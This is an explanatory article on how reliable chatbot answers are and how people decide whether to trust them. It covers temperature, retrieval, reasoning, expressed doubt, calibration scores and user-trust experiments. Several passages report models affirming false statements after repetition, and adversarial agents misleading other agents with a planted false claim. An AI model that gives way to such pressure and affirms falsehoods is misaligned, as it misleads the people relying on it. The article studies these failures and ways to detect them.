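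The university's account of the study lists three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-R1. Providers have since released newer versions of all seven. The share of false statements that a model affirmed under repetition ranged from about 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for GPT-3.5. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure subjects. The researchers ranked DeepSeek-R1 as the easiest to argue out of a correct position, but this shows little about its accuracy, because the ranking was mainly due to its frequent sarcasm, which they couldn't interpret reliably.

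Removing false claims from the prompt can make the output more reliable. In an experiment in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), AI agents had to schedule a meeting while adversarial agents falsely claimed that one participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted this claim and asked the question again. With the complete conversation in the prompt, 58% of the answers were false and 18% were correct. When the researchers removed a selected set of messages that repeated the claim, 2% were false and 80% were correct.

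Removing only the most influential message left 50% of the answers false, because the remaining repetitions still supported the claim. Removing the same number of messages as in the selected set, but choosing them at random, left 41% false. The researchers had chosen cases in which the agents had already been misled, so the 58% does not estimate how often false claims succeed in general.

### Temperature and repeated runs

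The model gives each possible next token a score. The system divides the scores by the temperature, *T*, and turns the results into probabilities. A token with score *s* gets a probability proportional to e^(*s*/*T*), so a lower temperature widens the gap between high and low scores. With three tokens that score 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

| Token's score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
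|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 87% | 100% |
| 1 | 24% | 12% | 0% |
| 0 | 9% | 2% | 0% |

The middle column adds up to 101% because of rounding. At temperature 0, the system can't divide by zero, so it picks the token with the highest score.

Suppose these tokens are possible numbers of days in an answer about refunds. If the correct number has the highest score, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises its chance of being chosen from 67% to 100%. If the correct number has the second-highest score, the same change lowers its chance from 24% to zero. A low temperature makes the model give its highest-scoring answer more often, whether or not that answer is correct.

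Even at temperature 0, the same prompt can produce different texts. Computers round numbers during a calculation, so the order of the steps can affect the result. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and the same happens when it adds the other 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. In a language model, the order of the steps can depend on which other requests the same processor is handling at that moment. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and it then chooses every later token based on a different text.

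*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured these shifts in four small models on several kinds of processor. The shifts were largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller for those near 0 or 1. Output should therefore vary less when the model gives each token it chooses a probability near 1, although a long answer has more points at which it can diverge.

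Raising the temperature can make a model's text vary much more between runs. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, ran the same prompts 20 or 30 times on two small models and divided the number of distinct texts by the number of runs. At temperature 0, the result was 24% for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, or about seven and three different texts in 30 runs. At 0.7, it was 99% for both, so almost every run produced a new text. But these figures count all differences in wording, including harmless ones such as "30 days" versus "thirty days".

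Differences in correctness are rarer. Faghih and colleagues found that, at temperature 0, repeating a prompt changed whether the answer was correct in 0.2% to 4.9% of paired runs, while rewording it did so in up to 16.4%. At temperature 0.7, rewording changed correctness more often than repetition in 11 of 12 comparisons. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for rewording and 6.6% for repetition. A shop that tests its chatbot by sending the same message five times will therefore tend to overestimate how reliable it is for customers who word the question differently.

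### Stable answers that are wrong

Repeated runs measure consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. When the leading models in Ku's tests missed a question, they typically chose the same wrong answer all five times.

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) shows the same problem in a scientific task. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on how active various genes were under two conditions, and compared their selections with those of a standard statistical program. Each model answered each prompt ten times. Riasat measured agreement as the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in either.

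When asked for the top 20 genes from a borderline group, each of the three models repeated its own list in all ten runs. All three would therefore have been rated perfect on consistency alone, but only Gemini's list fully matched the reference. GPT-5.2's list scored 0.14 for agreement with the reference, and Claude's shared no genes with it.

Riasat then asked each model for its top 20 genes in two slightly different wordings. Each wording again produced stable answers, but the amount of overlap between the two lists varied by model. GPT-5.2's lists shared about 17 genes (an overlap of 0.74), Gemini's about three (0.08) and Claude's all 20 (1.00). Gemini, the only model to match the reference in the earlier task, changed its list the most.

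Part of this change may have been appropriate, since one wording stressed statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, which Riasat acknowledges may have changed the task. Claude's output was stable but still unreliable, as it matched none of the reference genes in three tasks and, in another, listed 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. Such uniform failure could also come from a fault in how the table reached the model. In either case, repeating the prompt did not reveal the problem, but checking the names against the table would have done so immediately.

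### Retrieved documents and web search

Retrieval adds documents from a company's files or the web to the prompt. It can supply facts the model never learned, such as this year's refund policy, but the model may follow a document that is wrong or applies to a different case.

Restrepo and colleagues measured both effects by choosing the clinical text that accompanied each X-ray. They used equal numbers of normal and abnormal cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

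| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | LLaVA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 67% | 68% | 50% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% | 78% |
| X-ray and matching text | 83% | 83% | 78% |
| X-ray and text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis | 18% | 17% | 20% |

Matching text raised GPT-5's accuracy by 16 points, while text from the opposite kind of patient lowered it by 49. A model that ignored the image and followed the text would be right 83% of the time with matching text and about 17% with the opposite text, and GPT-5's accuracy was almost exactly the same. Replacing the image and keeping the text hardly changed the results.

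Irrelevant text did much less harm to the strongest models. When the researchers added five unrelated reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84% and Gemini's from 86% to 85%. Accuracy fell from 79% to 66% for LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, and from 85% to 71% for MedGemma 1.5, a medical model.

The experiment suggests that a stray page about delivery times would be less likely to mislead a refund chatbot with a strong model than last year's refund policy would, although it tested only one simple decision about chest X-rays and didn't involve a search system. Unlike the X-ray models, the chatbot has no image or other evidence that could reveal the mistake.

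The wording of a question can still affect the answer when the model has good documents to work from. Alkaeed and colleagues cite a study by Yun and colleagues in which positive and negative phrasings of a medical question could produce contradictory answers from the same retrieved evidence.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before answering. The model uses the earlier steps when it writes each new one, so it can build on previous results instead of having to reach the answer immediately. Providers often let users turn this reasoning off or set how much the model does.

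Ku could switch reasoning off completely for two models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. On the 1,037 admission-test questions, reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy from 95.5% to 98.8%, correcting 38 answers and making three correct ones wrong. It raised Claude's accuracy from 95.4% to 97.9%. Claude's gain came almost entirely from logic questions, where accuracy rose by 3.9 points, compared with 0.2 for reading comprehension. On 77 newer questions, switching reasoning off lowered GPT-5's accuracy by about 5 points and Claude's by about 8.

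A long chain of reasoning doesn't guarantee a good answer. Two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning wrote similar-looking steps but scored below 64% on the same 1,037 questions.

Reasoning can also make a model less dependable across wordings. When Faghih and colleagues switched it on in six sizes of Qwen3, the share of school mathematics problems answered correctly in every wording rose by more than accuracy did. On MMLU, average accuracy fell by 3 points, but the share of questions answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9. The 8B version became 6.2 points more accurate on the original wordings while this share fell by 4.4 points, so an organisation that looked only at benchmark accuracy would have thought this version had improved.

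### Which prompting advice has experimental support?

Ku's second prompt combined two common pieces of advice, giving the model an expert role and telling it to work step by step, but it made no meaningful difference to the strongest models' overall scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse on logic questions with this prompt than with the simpler ones. Earlier research found large gains from asking for intermediate steps, but newer reasoning models produce them without being asked. The test covered only multiple-choice questions, so a role might still help with the tone or level of detail of a longer answer.

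Asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer helps some models more than others. In Ku's tests, doing this with five attempts per question added 4 to 5 points for the two small models and less than 2 for the leading models, which tended to repeat their errors.

Giving a model worked examples can help, but bad examples can do harm. *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of prompting eight models to judge how far members of a network should trust one another. The best combinations of model and prompt were right more than 97% of the time on basic questions about trust, but the models were highly sensitive to the quality of the examples.

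The evidence better supports starting a new conversation after a false claim has entered the old one. According to Financial Express, Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues used new conversations to show seven models their own earlier replies affirming false statements, and four of the models corrected every one. The meeting experiment also supports starting a new conversation, as long as the user doesn't repeat the false claim there. For a similar reason, it makes sense to ask "are sale items refundable?" without suggesting an answer, although how much this helps will depend on the model and the subject.

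Less evidence supports searching for one ideal wording. Sadrieh tested different prompt templates on four models and found that a single template was rarely the best or the worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variation in results for individual examples came from the particular combination of template and example. The prompt that works best for the refund chatbot on questions about shoes may therefore do worse than another on questions about gift cards.

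## What makes an answer look trustworthy, and do those signs track accuracy?

People who can't check an answer have to judge it by visible signs, such as how fluent and friendly it is, how much detail it gives, whether it links to sources and whether it admits any doubt. A sign helps only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. If the refund chatbot adds a clear explanation to every reply, customers may believe it more readily, but they won't be able to tell from the explanations which replies are wrong.

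Most experiments on these signs test how people react to them. Researchers usually choose which answers carry a sign, so measuring how often that sign accompanies errors in real products requires other evidence.

### Fluency and conversational tone

Fluency is a poor sign of accuracy, since wrong answers can be just as fluent as right ones. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, communication scientists there found that users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The eloquence may have made up for the errors, or users may have noticed neither the errors nor the difference in style.

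In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people found false information more credible when it came from a chatty AI assistant than from an impersonal one (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one of several sample questions and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you, but a simple habit can help*, the chatty version used small talk, remembered details and typed its replies out gradually, while the other version replied instantly and impersonally. Liao and Sundar think conversation weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and judgement.

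The assistant gave everyone false information, so the experiment can't show whether a chatty tone makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The same tone might also have made them more likely to believe correct answers, had it given them any.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to encourage checking. Some participants saw a small icon warning of possible errors, some had to click a button that checked the answer against evidence, some could choose whether to click it, and some had no such tool. The icon alone made no difference. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, which about half of those given the choice did. People who chose to check may have been more sceptical from the start. The claims being checked were false, so the result shows that the tool can expose an error, but not that it preserves trust in correct answers.

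Friendliness may not always be harmful. *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, reports an experiment with a difficult quiz in which, as the title indicates, politeness made users less susceptible to hallucinations. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding on small talk, which is different from politeness and was tested with a single health question rather than a quiz. Together, the two findings make it hard to give users a simple rule about tone.

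### Explanations and length

Chatbots usually add supporting details to an answer without being asked. These details give reasons to believe the answer, but don't necessarily describe how the model arrived at it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how such explanations affect people's decisions.

In the first part of one study, 16 people were observed using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and the participant ended up agreeing with it in nine. Their confidence in those nine answers averaged 6.15 on a seven-point scale, slightly higher than the 5.97 average when they agreed with a right answer.

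In the main experiment, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw replies from an imaginary system called Theta, which was wrong half the time, though nobody told them so. Some replies gave only the answer, while others added an explanation, three links to sources, or both. Participants could open the links but not search the web. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy across the questions Theta got right and those it got wrong.

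| What the reply contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers had no sources, explanations raised participants' agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by almost 5. They also made participants more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a correct answer without sources, 71% of participants wrote a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, compared with 28% if it had one.

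When a reply included an explanation but no sources, participants judged wrong answers to be almost as well justified as right ones, with average ratings of 5.51 and 5.52 out of 7. The researchers had produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer to each question was correct and then why the wrong one was. ChatGPT wrote a convincing case for both, so the mere presence of an explanation is not evidence that an answer is correct.

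Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations also made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy.

When they saw only the answer, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to be more plausible. The agreement rates would probably differ for everyday questions.

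The most useful kind of reply also depends on how often the system is right. If Theta were right 90% of the time, and participants agreed with its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would be right 72% of the time with explanations alone and 69% with sources alone. This reverses the order in the table. Adding explanations to a shop's accurate chatbot might therefore improve customers' decisions overall, even though they would also believe more of its errors.

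### Sources

Sources were the only addition that raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. In answers without explanations, sources raised agreement by 6 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 10 when Theta was wrong. Kim and colleagues found that the linked pages were all real and relevant, and tended to be accurate. A participant who opened a link after reading a wrong answer therefore had a good chance of finding information that contradicted the answer.

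Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Opening a link may not account for this whole difference, because participants chose whether to do it. They spent about two minutes on questions where they opened a link and one minute on the others.

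Some participants treated the links themselves as evidence of accuracy. One wrote that answers seemed more credible if Theta supplied sources, and others saw missing links as a warning. Neither reaction would have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones in this experiment, because the researchers attached links to both equally often.

A list of sources can be even less informative in real products. In the Deakin University study, many of the citations ChatGPT invented had working links, so counting links does not help a reader spot fabricated sources.

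### Contradictions within an answer

An answer that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, so a contradiction is one of the few signs of error that readers can find without an outside source. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in three of ChatGPT's 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of its 12 for right answers. In one reply, ChatGPT wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. In another, it wrote that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs.

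Participants were less likely to accept wrong answers when the explanation contradicted them, but they still accepted most of them. They agreed with 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of the wrong answers that came with a consistent explanation.

This comparison is weaker than the one for sources because the researchers didn't add the contradictions themselves. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. The replies were also under 180 words and needed no special knowledge. Kim and colleagues warn that contradictions may have little effect in long or technical answers, where people are less likely to notice them.

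A contradiction is a good reason to doubt an answer, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct, since nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were perfectly consistent.

### Expressed doubt

A phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" could be very useful if wrong answers were much more likely to contain it than right ones. Suppose the refund chatbot gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and expresses doubt in 90 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. Then 40% of its doubtful answers are wrong, compared with about 5% of the rest. If it instead expresses doubt in 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, customers can't use the phrase to spot errors, because one answer in ten is wrong with or without it.

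In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how people react when an AI expresses doubt. In September 2023, 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine, using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers presented as coming from an imaginary search engine. The researchers had adapted these from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's unclear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so participants couldn't use the doubt to tell which were wrong.

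| Group | Agreed with the system | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, "It's unclear" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt made participants about 9 points more accurate. Impersonal doubt had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. Participants in the first-person group did about equally well on questions where the system expressed doubt and questions where it didn't (76% and 74%), so the first-person wording seems to have made people more careful in general. An additional analysis suggests that participants did better mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers.

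Even with this gain, they were no more accurate than people who had no AI answers and nearly always searched the internet. This was partly because the system was often wrong, and a more accurate one might have helped. People who saw first-person doubt were also less willing to use the system again, so providers may have a commercial reason to avoid the phrase.

None of this shows that real models express doubt about the answers they are more likely to get wrong. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that expressions of confidence and doubt from earlier models, including GPT-3, didn't match accuracy well. If a model expresses doubt at random, people may still check more, but they will waste some of that effort on correct answers.

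In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park had participants ask a chatbot quiz questions and decide whether to accept its answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers began with "I'm not sure", and every answer linked to either a page that supported it or an unrelated one. Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the chatbot expressed doubt and 30% when it didn't. Doubt lowered acceptance from 63% to 57% when the linked page supported the answer, and from 60% to 50% when it was unrelated.

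This was a pilot study with only six participants, and Sohn and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. With 60 answers for each combination, the difference between the two drops is about two answers. Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. Participants reportedly accepted 55% of all answers with unrelated citations, but only 16% of those whose source they opened. If both figures are right, they accepted practically every such answer they didn't check, compared with about 62% of the unchecked answers with matching citations, even though they couldn't tell the two kinds apart without opening the source.

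The study is therefore weak evidence that expressing doubt and citing sources work well together, although a phrase that prompts people to open a source is plausibly most useful when the source is worth reading.

### Scoring stated confidence

A system can also state its confidence as a percentage, which testers can compare with its accuracy. They usually do this with a score called expected calibration error. They group the answers by stated confidence, find the difference between the average stated confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight. For groups *g* with *n* answers each out of a total of *N*:

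error = Σ (*n*<sub>*g*</sub> / *N*) × |share right<sub>*g*</sub> − stated confidence<sub>*g*</sub>|

Suppose the refund chatbot answers 100 questions as follows:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Difference | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The expected calibration error is 0.10, so the chatbot's stated confidence is off by 10 percentage points on average. Its confidence is accurate for half of the answers and 20 points too high for the other half. The score alone doesn't show this split, or whether the chatbot is overconfident or underconfident.

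The score also doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Since 65 of the 100 answers are right, the chatbot could reduce the score to zero by stating 65% every time, but its confidence would then not separate them at all. The original percentages do so a little. Across all pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one has the higher confidence in 31% and the wrong one in 20%, with ties in the rest. The shop could keep this advantage and remove the error by displaying 70% whenever the chatbot states 90%, if new questions resemble the ones it tested.

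The result also depends on how testers group the answers. Suppose they group all answers given with 80% to 100% confidence. The group contains 25 answers stated at 80%, all of them right, and 25 stated at 100%, of which 20 are right. The average confidence and the share of right answers are both 90%, so the group appears perfectly calibrated, even though the chatbot was underconfident by 20 points on the first 25 answers and overconfident by 20 points on the other 25.

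Kim and colleagues noted in their 2024 review that studies had often found models to be overconfident, but those models are now old. The newer AA-Omniscience results also suggest that models often fail to recognise their likely errors or to act on them. That test can't measure calibration error, though, because models aren't asked to state their confidence as a percentage.

A model's usual explanations can leave out information about its likely errors. Steyvers and colleagues compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with the confidence of people who read them. With the model's ordinary explanations, people overestimated how accurate the answers were, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's did. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. Unlike the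 random doubt in the medical experiment, this doubt appeared where the model was less confident, so it could help people choose between answers as well as make them more cautious.

### Comparing repeated answers

The probability of a text is how likely the model is to produce that exact wording, not how likely the text is to be true. A model may split its probability between "30 days", "thirty days" and "a month from delivery", so each wording has a low probability even if the model almost always gives roughly the same deadline. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by measuring how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

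To calculate it, the system answers the same question several times at a temperature above 0. A language model then groups the answers by meaning, for example by checking whether each implies the other. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, semantic entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all the groups, where ln is the natural logarithm. Ten answers about the refund deadline could give these results:

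| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 8, 1 and 1 | 0.64 |
| 4, 3 and 3 | 1.09 |
| ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

With groups of 8, 1 and 1, for example, the calculation is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.18 + 0.23 + 0.23. The shop could send a question to staff whenever the result exceeds a limit. It would have to choose that limit by testing on questions with known answers, because the formula doesn't determine how much disagreement is too much.

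Generating ten answers costs about ten times as much as generating one, and grouping them can be hard. "You have 30 days" and "you have 30 days if the shoes are unworn" might go into the same group even though the difference matters to a customer with worn shoes. Disagreement can also be harmless. If a customer asks for an example of something the shop will exchange, ten different answers could all be right.

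Semantic entropy mainly misses errors that the model repeats every time. If the chatbot retrieves last year's policy and gives the old deadline in all ten answers, semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. People can also mistake consistency for accuracy. Some participants in the study of 16 users said they had become more confident because ChatGPT kept giving the same answer.

How much semantic entropy helps therefore depends on the kind of errors a system makes. If the imaginary chatbot A gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked a given one of its ten bad questions, semantic entropy will detect none of those errors. When chatbot B's ten answers to a question split nine to one, the entropy is 0.33, and the shop can avoid the error by using the answer that appears nine times.

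## Do people learn from experience which answers to trust?

Someone who uses the same chatbot every day can judge it by its past answers as well as by how the latest one looks. A user who remembers three wrong answers about tax, for example, might stop asking it about tax. But this only works if the user found out those answers were wrong. Experiments suggest that people learn quite quickly when they are told the correct answers, but very little otherwise.

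### Five conversations with an advisor

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth) instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers had assigned.

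In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants switched to an AI advisor's answer in that conversation.

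| Experiment and last question | Told the correct answers? | Advisor always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: one they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: one they had confidently right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: one they had confidently right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
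| 4: one they were confident about, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The third experiment tests feedback most clearly, because the researchers randomly assigned its 420 students to receive feedback or not. Students who saw the correct answers followed a previously helpful advisor far more often than an unhelpful one. Those who didn't see them followed the unhelpful advisor slightly more often, though this difference could be due to chance.

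In that experiment the advisor's last answer was always wrong, so the 67% of people with feedback who followed the helpful advisor gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of. Without feedback, only 38% followed the advisor. People with feedback had seen the advisor get four answers out of four right, so trusting the fifth was fairly sensible by the standard Passi and colleagues prefer, expected correctness. But feedback on the earlier answers gave them no way to tell that the fifth was wrong.

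Participants also sometimes followed an advisor they recognised as poor. In the first experiment, they rated the advisor that had always been wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% took its advice on the last question. The researchers estimated that people with no idea of the answer would switch by chance 40% of the time on average, so the advisor's arguments still had some influence.

### High trust from the start

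Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin with high trust in the advisor and lose it when they learn of errors. When GPT-5 disagreed with participants in their first conversation, they took its side 83% of the time. In the first experiment, for example, the share of disagreements in which participants sided with the half-right advisor fell from 77% to 54% over the first four conversations. The researchers had expected people to distrust the advisor at first and to rely on it more once it had proved accurate.

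A good record may still have made people more likely to agree with the advisor. In the fourth experiment, agreement rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, which could have been chance. But the advisor had been right more often in the first conversations than in the last ones, so the comparison was unfair. When the researchers compared conversations in which the advisor was equally likely to be right, agreement rose from 74% to 90%. They hadn't planned this analysis, and the evidence for a rise was weaker when they ran it another way.

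The fourth experiment also compared GPT-5 with human advisors. Participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with a person in 65%, including conversations in which the advisor supported their original answer. When a participant and a human advisor disagreed in their first conversation, the advisor persuaded the participant only 50% of the time. A good record didn't help human advisors much either. In last conversations, participants followed advisors who had always been right 51% of the time and those who had been right half the time 45% of the time.

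This doesn't show that people prefer a machine's advice to an expert's, because the human advisors were other participants, who had to argue for an assigned answer even if they disagreed with it. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's, and they made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended the right answer, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One wrote that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Poor arguments like this may have cancelled out the benefit of being right. Participants who thought their human advisor was an AI were about as likely to follow its advice as those who thought it was a person, so the quality of the arguments probably mattered more than who participants thought was making them.

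### How far the results apply

Several features of the design made it hard to learn without feedback. The questions were so difficult that participants got only about half of them right, no better than guessing. They had five short conversations in one session and received no bonus for accuracy. The advisor deliberately argued for its assigned answer, whereas an ordinary chatbot's errors are usually unintended. An assistant that is always wrong is also unrealistic, although people without feedback followed the advisor that was right half the time just as readily.

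The design also removed a clue that people have outside the laboratory. Suppose someone is right about 80% of two-choice questions in their own field. A chatbot that is always right will agree with them 80% of the time, and one that is always wrong will agree 20% of the time, so frequent disagreement is a warning. In the experiments, participants were right on half of the first four questions and the advisor agreed with them on half, whether it was helpful or not, so they could not judge it by how often it agreed with them. Jones and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people did learn the quality of advice without feedback, but those people were guessing the years of historical events, where a very bad suggestion is easy to recognise.

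Participants used what they knew. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, those without feedback accepted 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones when the advisor disagreed with them. But rejecting a false answer didn't make them more sceptical of the next answer. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

Their own certainty wasn't a dependable guide either, since 45% of the answers they had given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers at the start, but they were no harder to mislead. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to mislead.

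### Why ordinary use teaches the wrong error rate

People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, which are the things they are least able to check. The results of following its advice may take months to appear, as with diet or finance, or may depend on other things too, as when a job application fails even though the advice was good. Some questions, such as how to handle a quarrel, may never have a clear outcome.

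Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and the user notices five. The user's experience then suggests an error rate of 5%, a quarter of the true one. The picture can be even more misleading when some subjects are familiar and others aren't:

| | Answers | Wrong | Noticed | Error rate the user sees | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects | 50 | 5 | 5 | 10% | 10% |
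| Unfamiliar subjects | 50 | 15 | 0 | 0% | 30% |
| All subjects | 100 | 20 | 5 | 5% | 20% |

This user would conclude that the chatbot is most reliable on the subjects where it makes the most mistakes. More experience wouldn't help, because another 100 answers of the same kind would show the same pattern.

The user could also choose the less accurate chatbot. If a second chatbot makes only ten errors in 100 answers, but the user notices eight of them, it will seem worse than the first. A provider could therefore improve a chatbot's reputation by making its errors harder to notice, without reducing how many it makes.

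### From one answer to the next

Users also have to judge from one answer whether others will be right. A customer who gets the right return address from the refund chatbot may expect it to get the rules for sale items right too. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this inference the human generalization function. They write it as *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), which is how likely a person thinks model *f* is to answer question *x* correctly, after seeing its answer to question *x*′.

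If these expectations are wrong, a better model can do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. Both answer all arithmetic questions correctly, and the second also answers all questions on multivariable calculus, which is the more advanced kind, but none on single-variable calculus. Adding 100 questions on each subject gives:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right on arithmetic | 100 | 100 |
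| Right on multivariable calculus | 0 | 100 |
| Right on single-variable calculus | 0 | 0 |
| What people use it for | Arithmetic only | All three |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% |

Model 2 is at least as good as Model 1 on every question. But people who see it solve advanced problems assume that it can solve easier ones, and send it 100 questions that it gets wrong. It also gives them 100 more right answers than Model 1, so they are worse off with Model 2 only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

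Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered another question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change it. A model trained on the results predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, so errors appear to influence people more than successes.

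The researchers then used these predictions to score how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight models. If *b* is a person's belief that the model will answer correctly and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each answer scores *y* × *b* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*) points. Confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones both raise the score, and *α* sets how much the doubt counts. Each value of *α* corresponds to a person who uses the model only when they are at least *α*/(1 + *α*) sure that its answer is right.

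GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models, 0.569 out of 1, for people who need to be 50% sure of an answer (*α* = 1), but the lowest, 0.379, for people who need to be 99% sure (*α* = 99). At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that are wrong. GPT-4 was the most capable model, but its successes seem to have made people too confident about the questions it would fail. After seeing Llama-2 70B, another of the eight, solve an economics problem, people raised their expectations for a simple arithmetic question, which it got wrong.

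This is modest evidence that a more capable model misleads people more. At the 99% threshold, scores varied by only 0.013, and the highest, 0.392, was for the much weaker Alpaca 7B. The researchers also estimated people's beliefs with their trained model and didn't observe anyone choosing tasks for GPT-4. All eight models are now old, and people's expectations may have changed since 2024. The reasoning still applies to newer models, though. If they make errors where people don't expect them, higher average accuracy won't necessarily help people know when to be careful.

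### After a confident error

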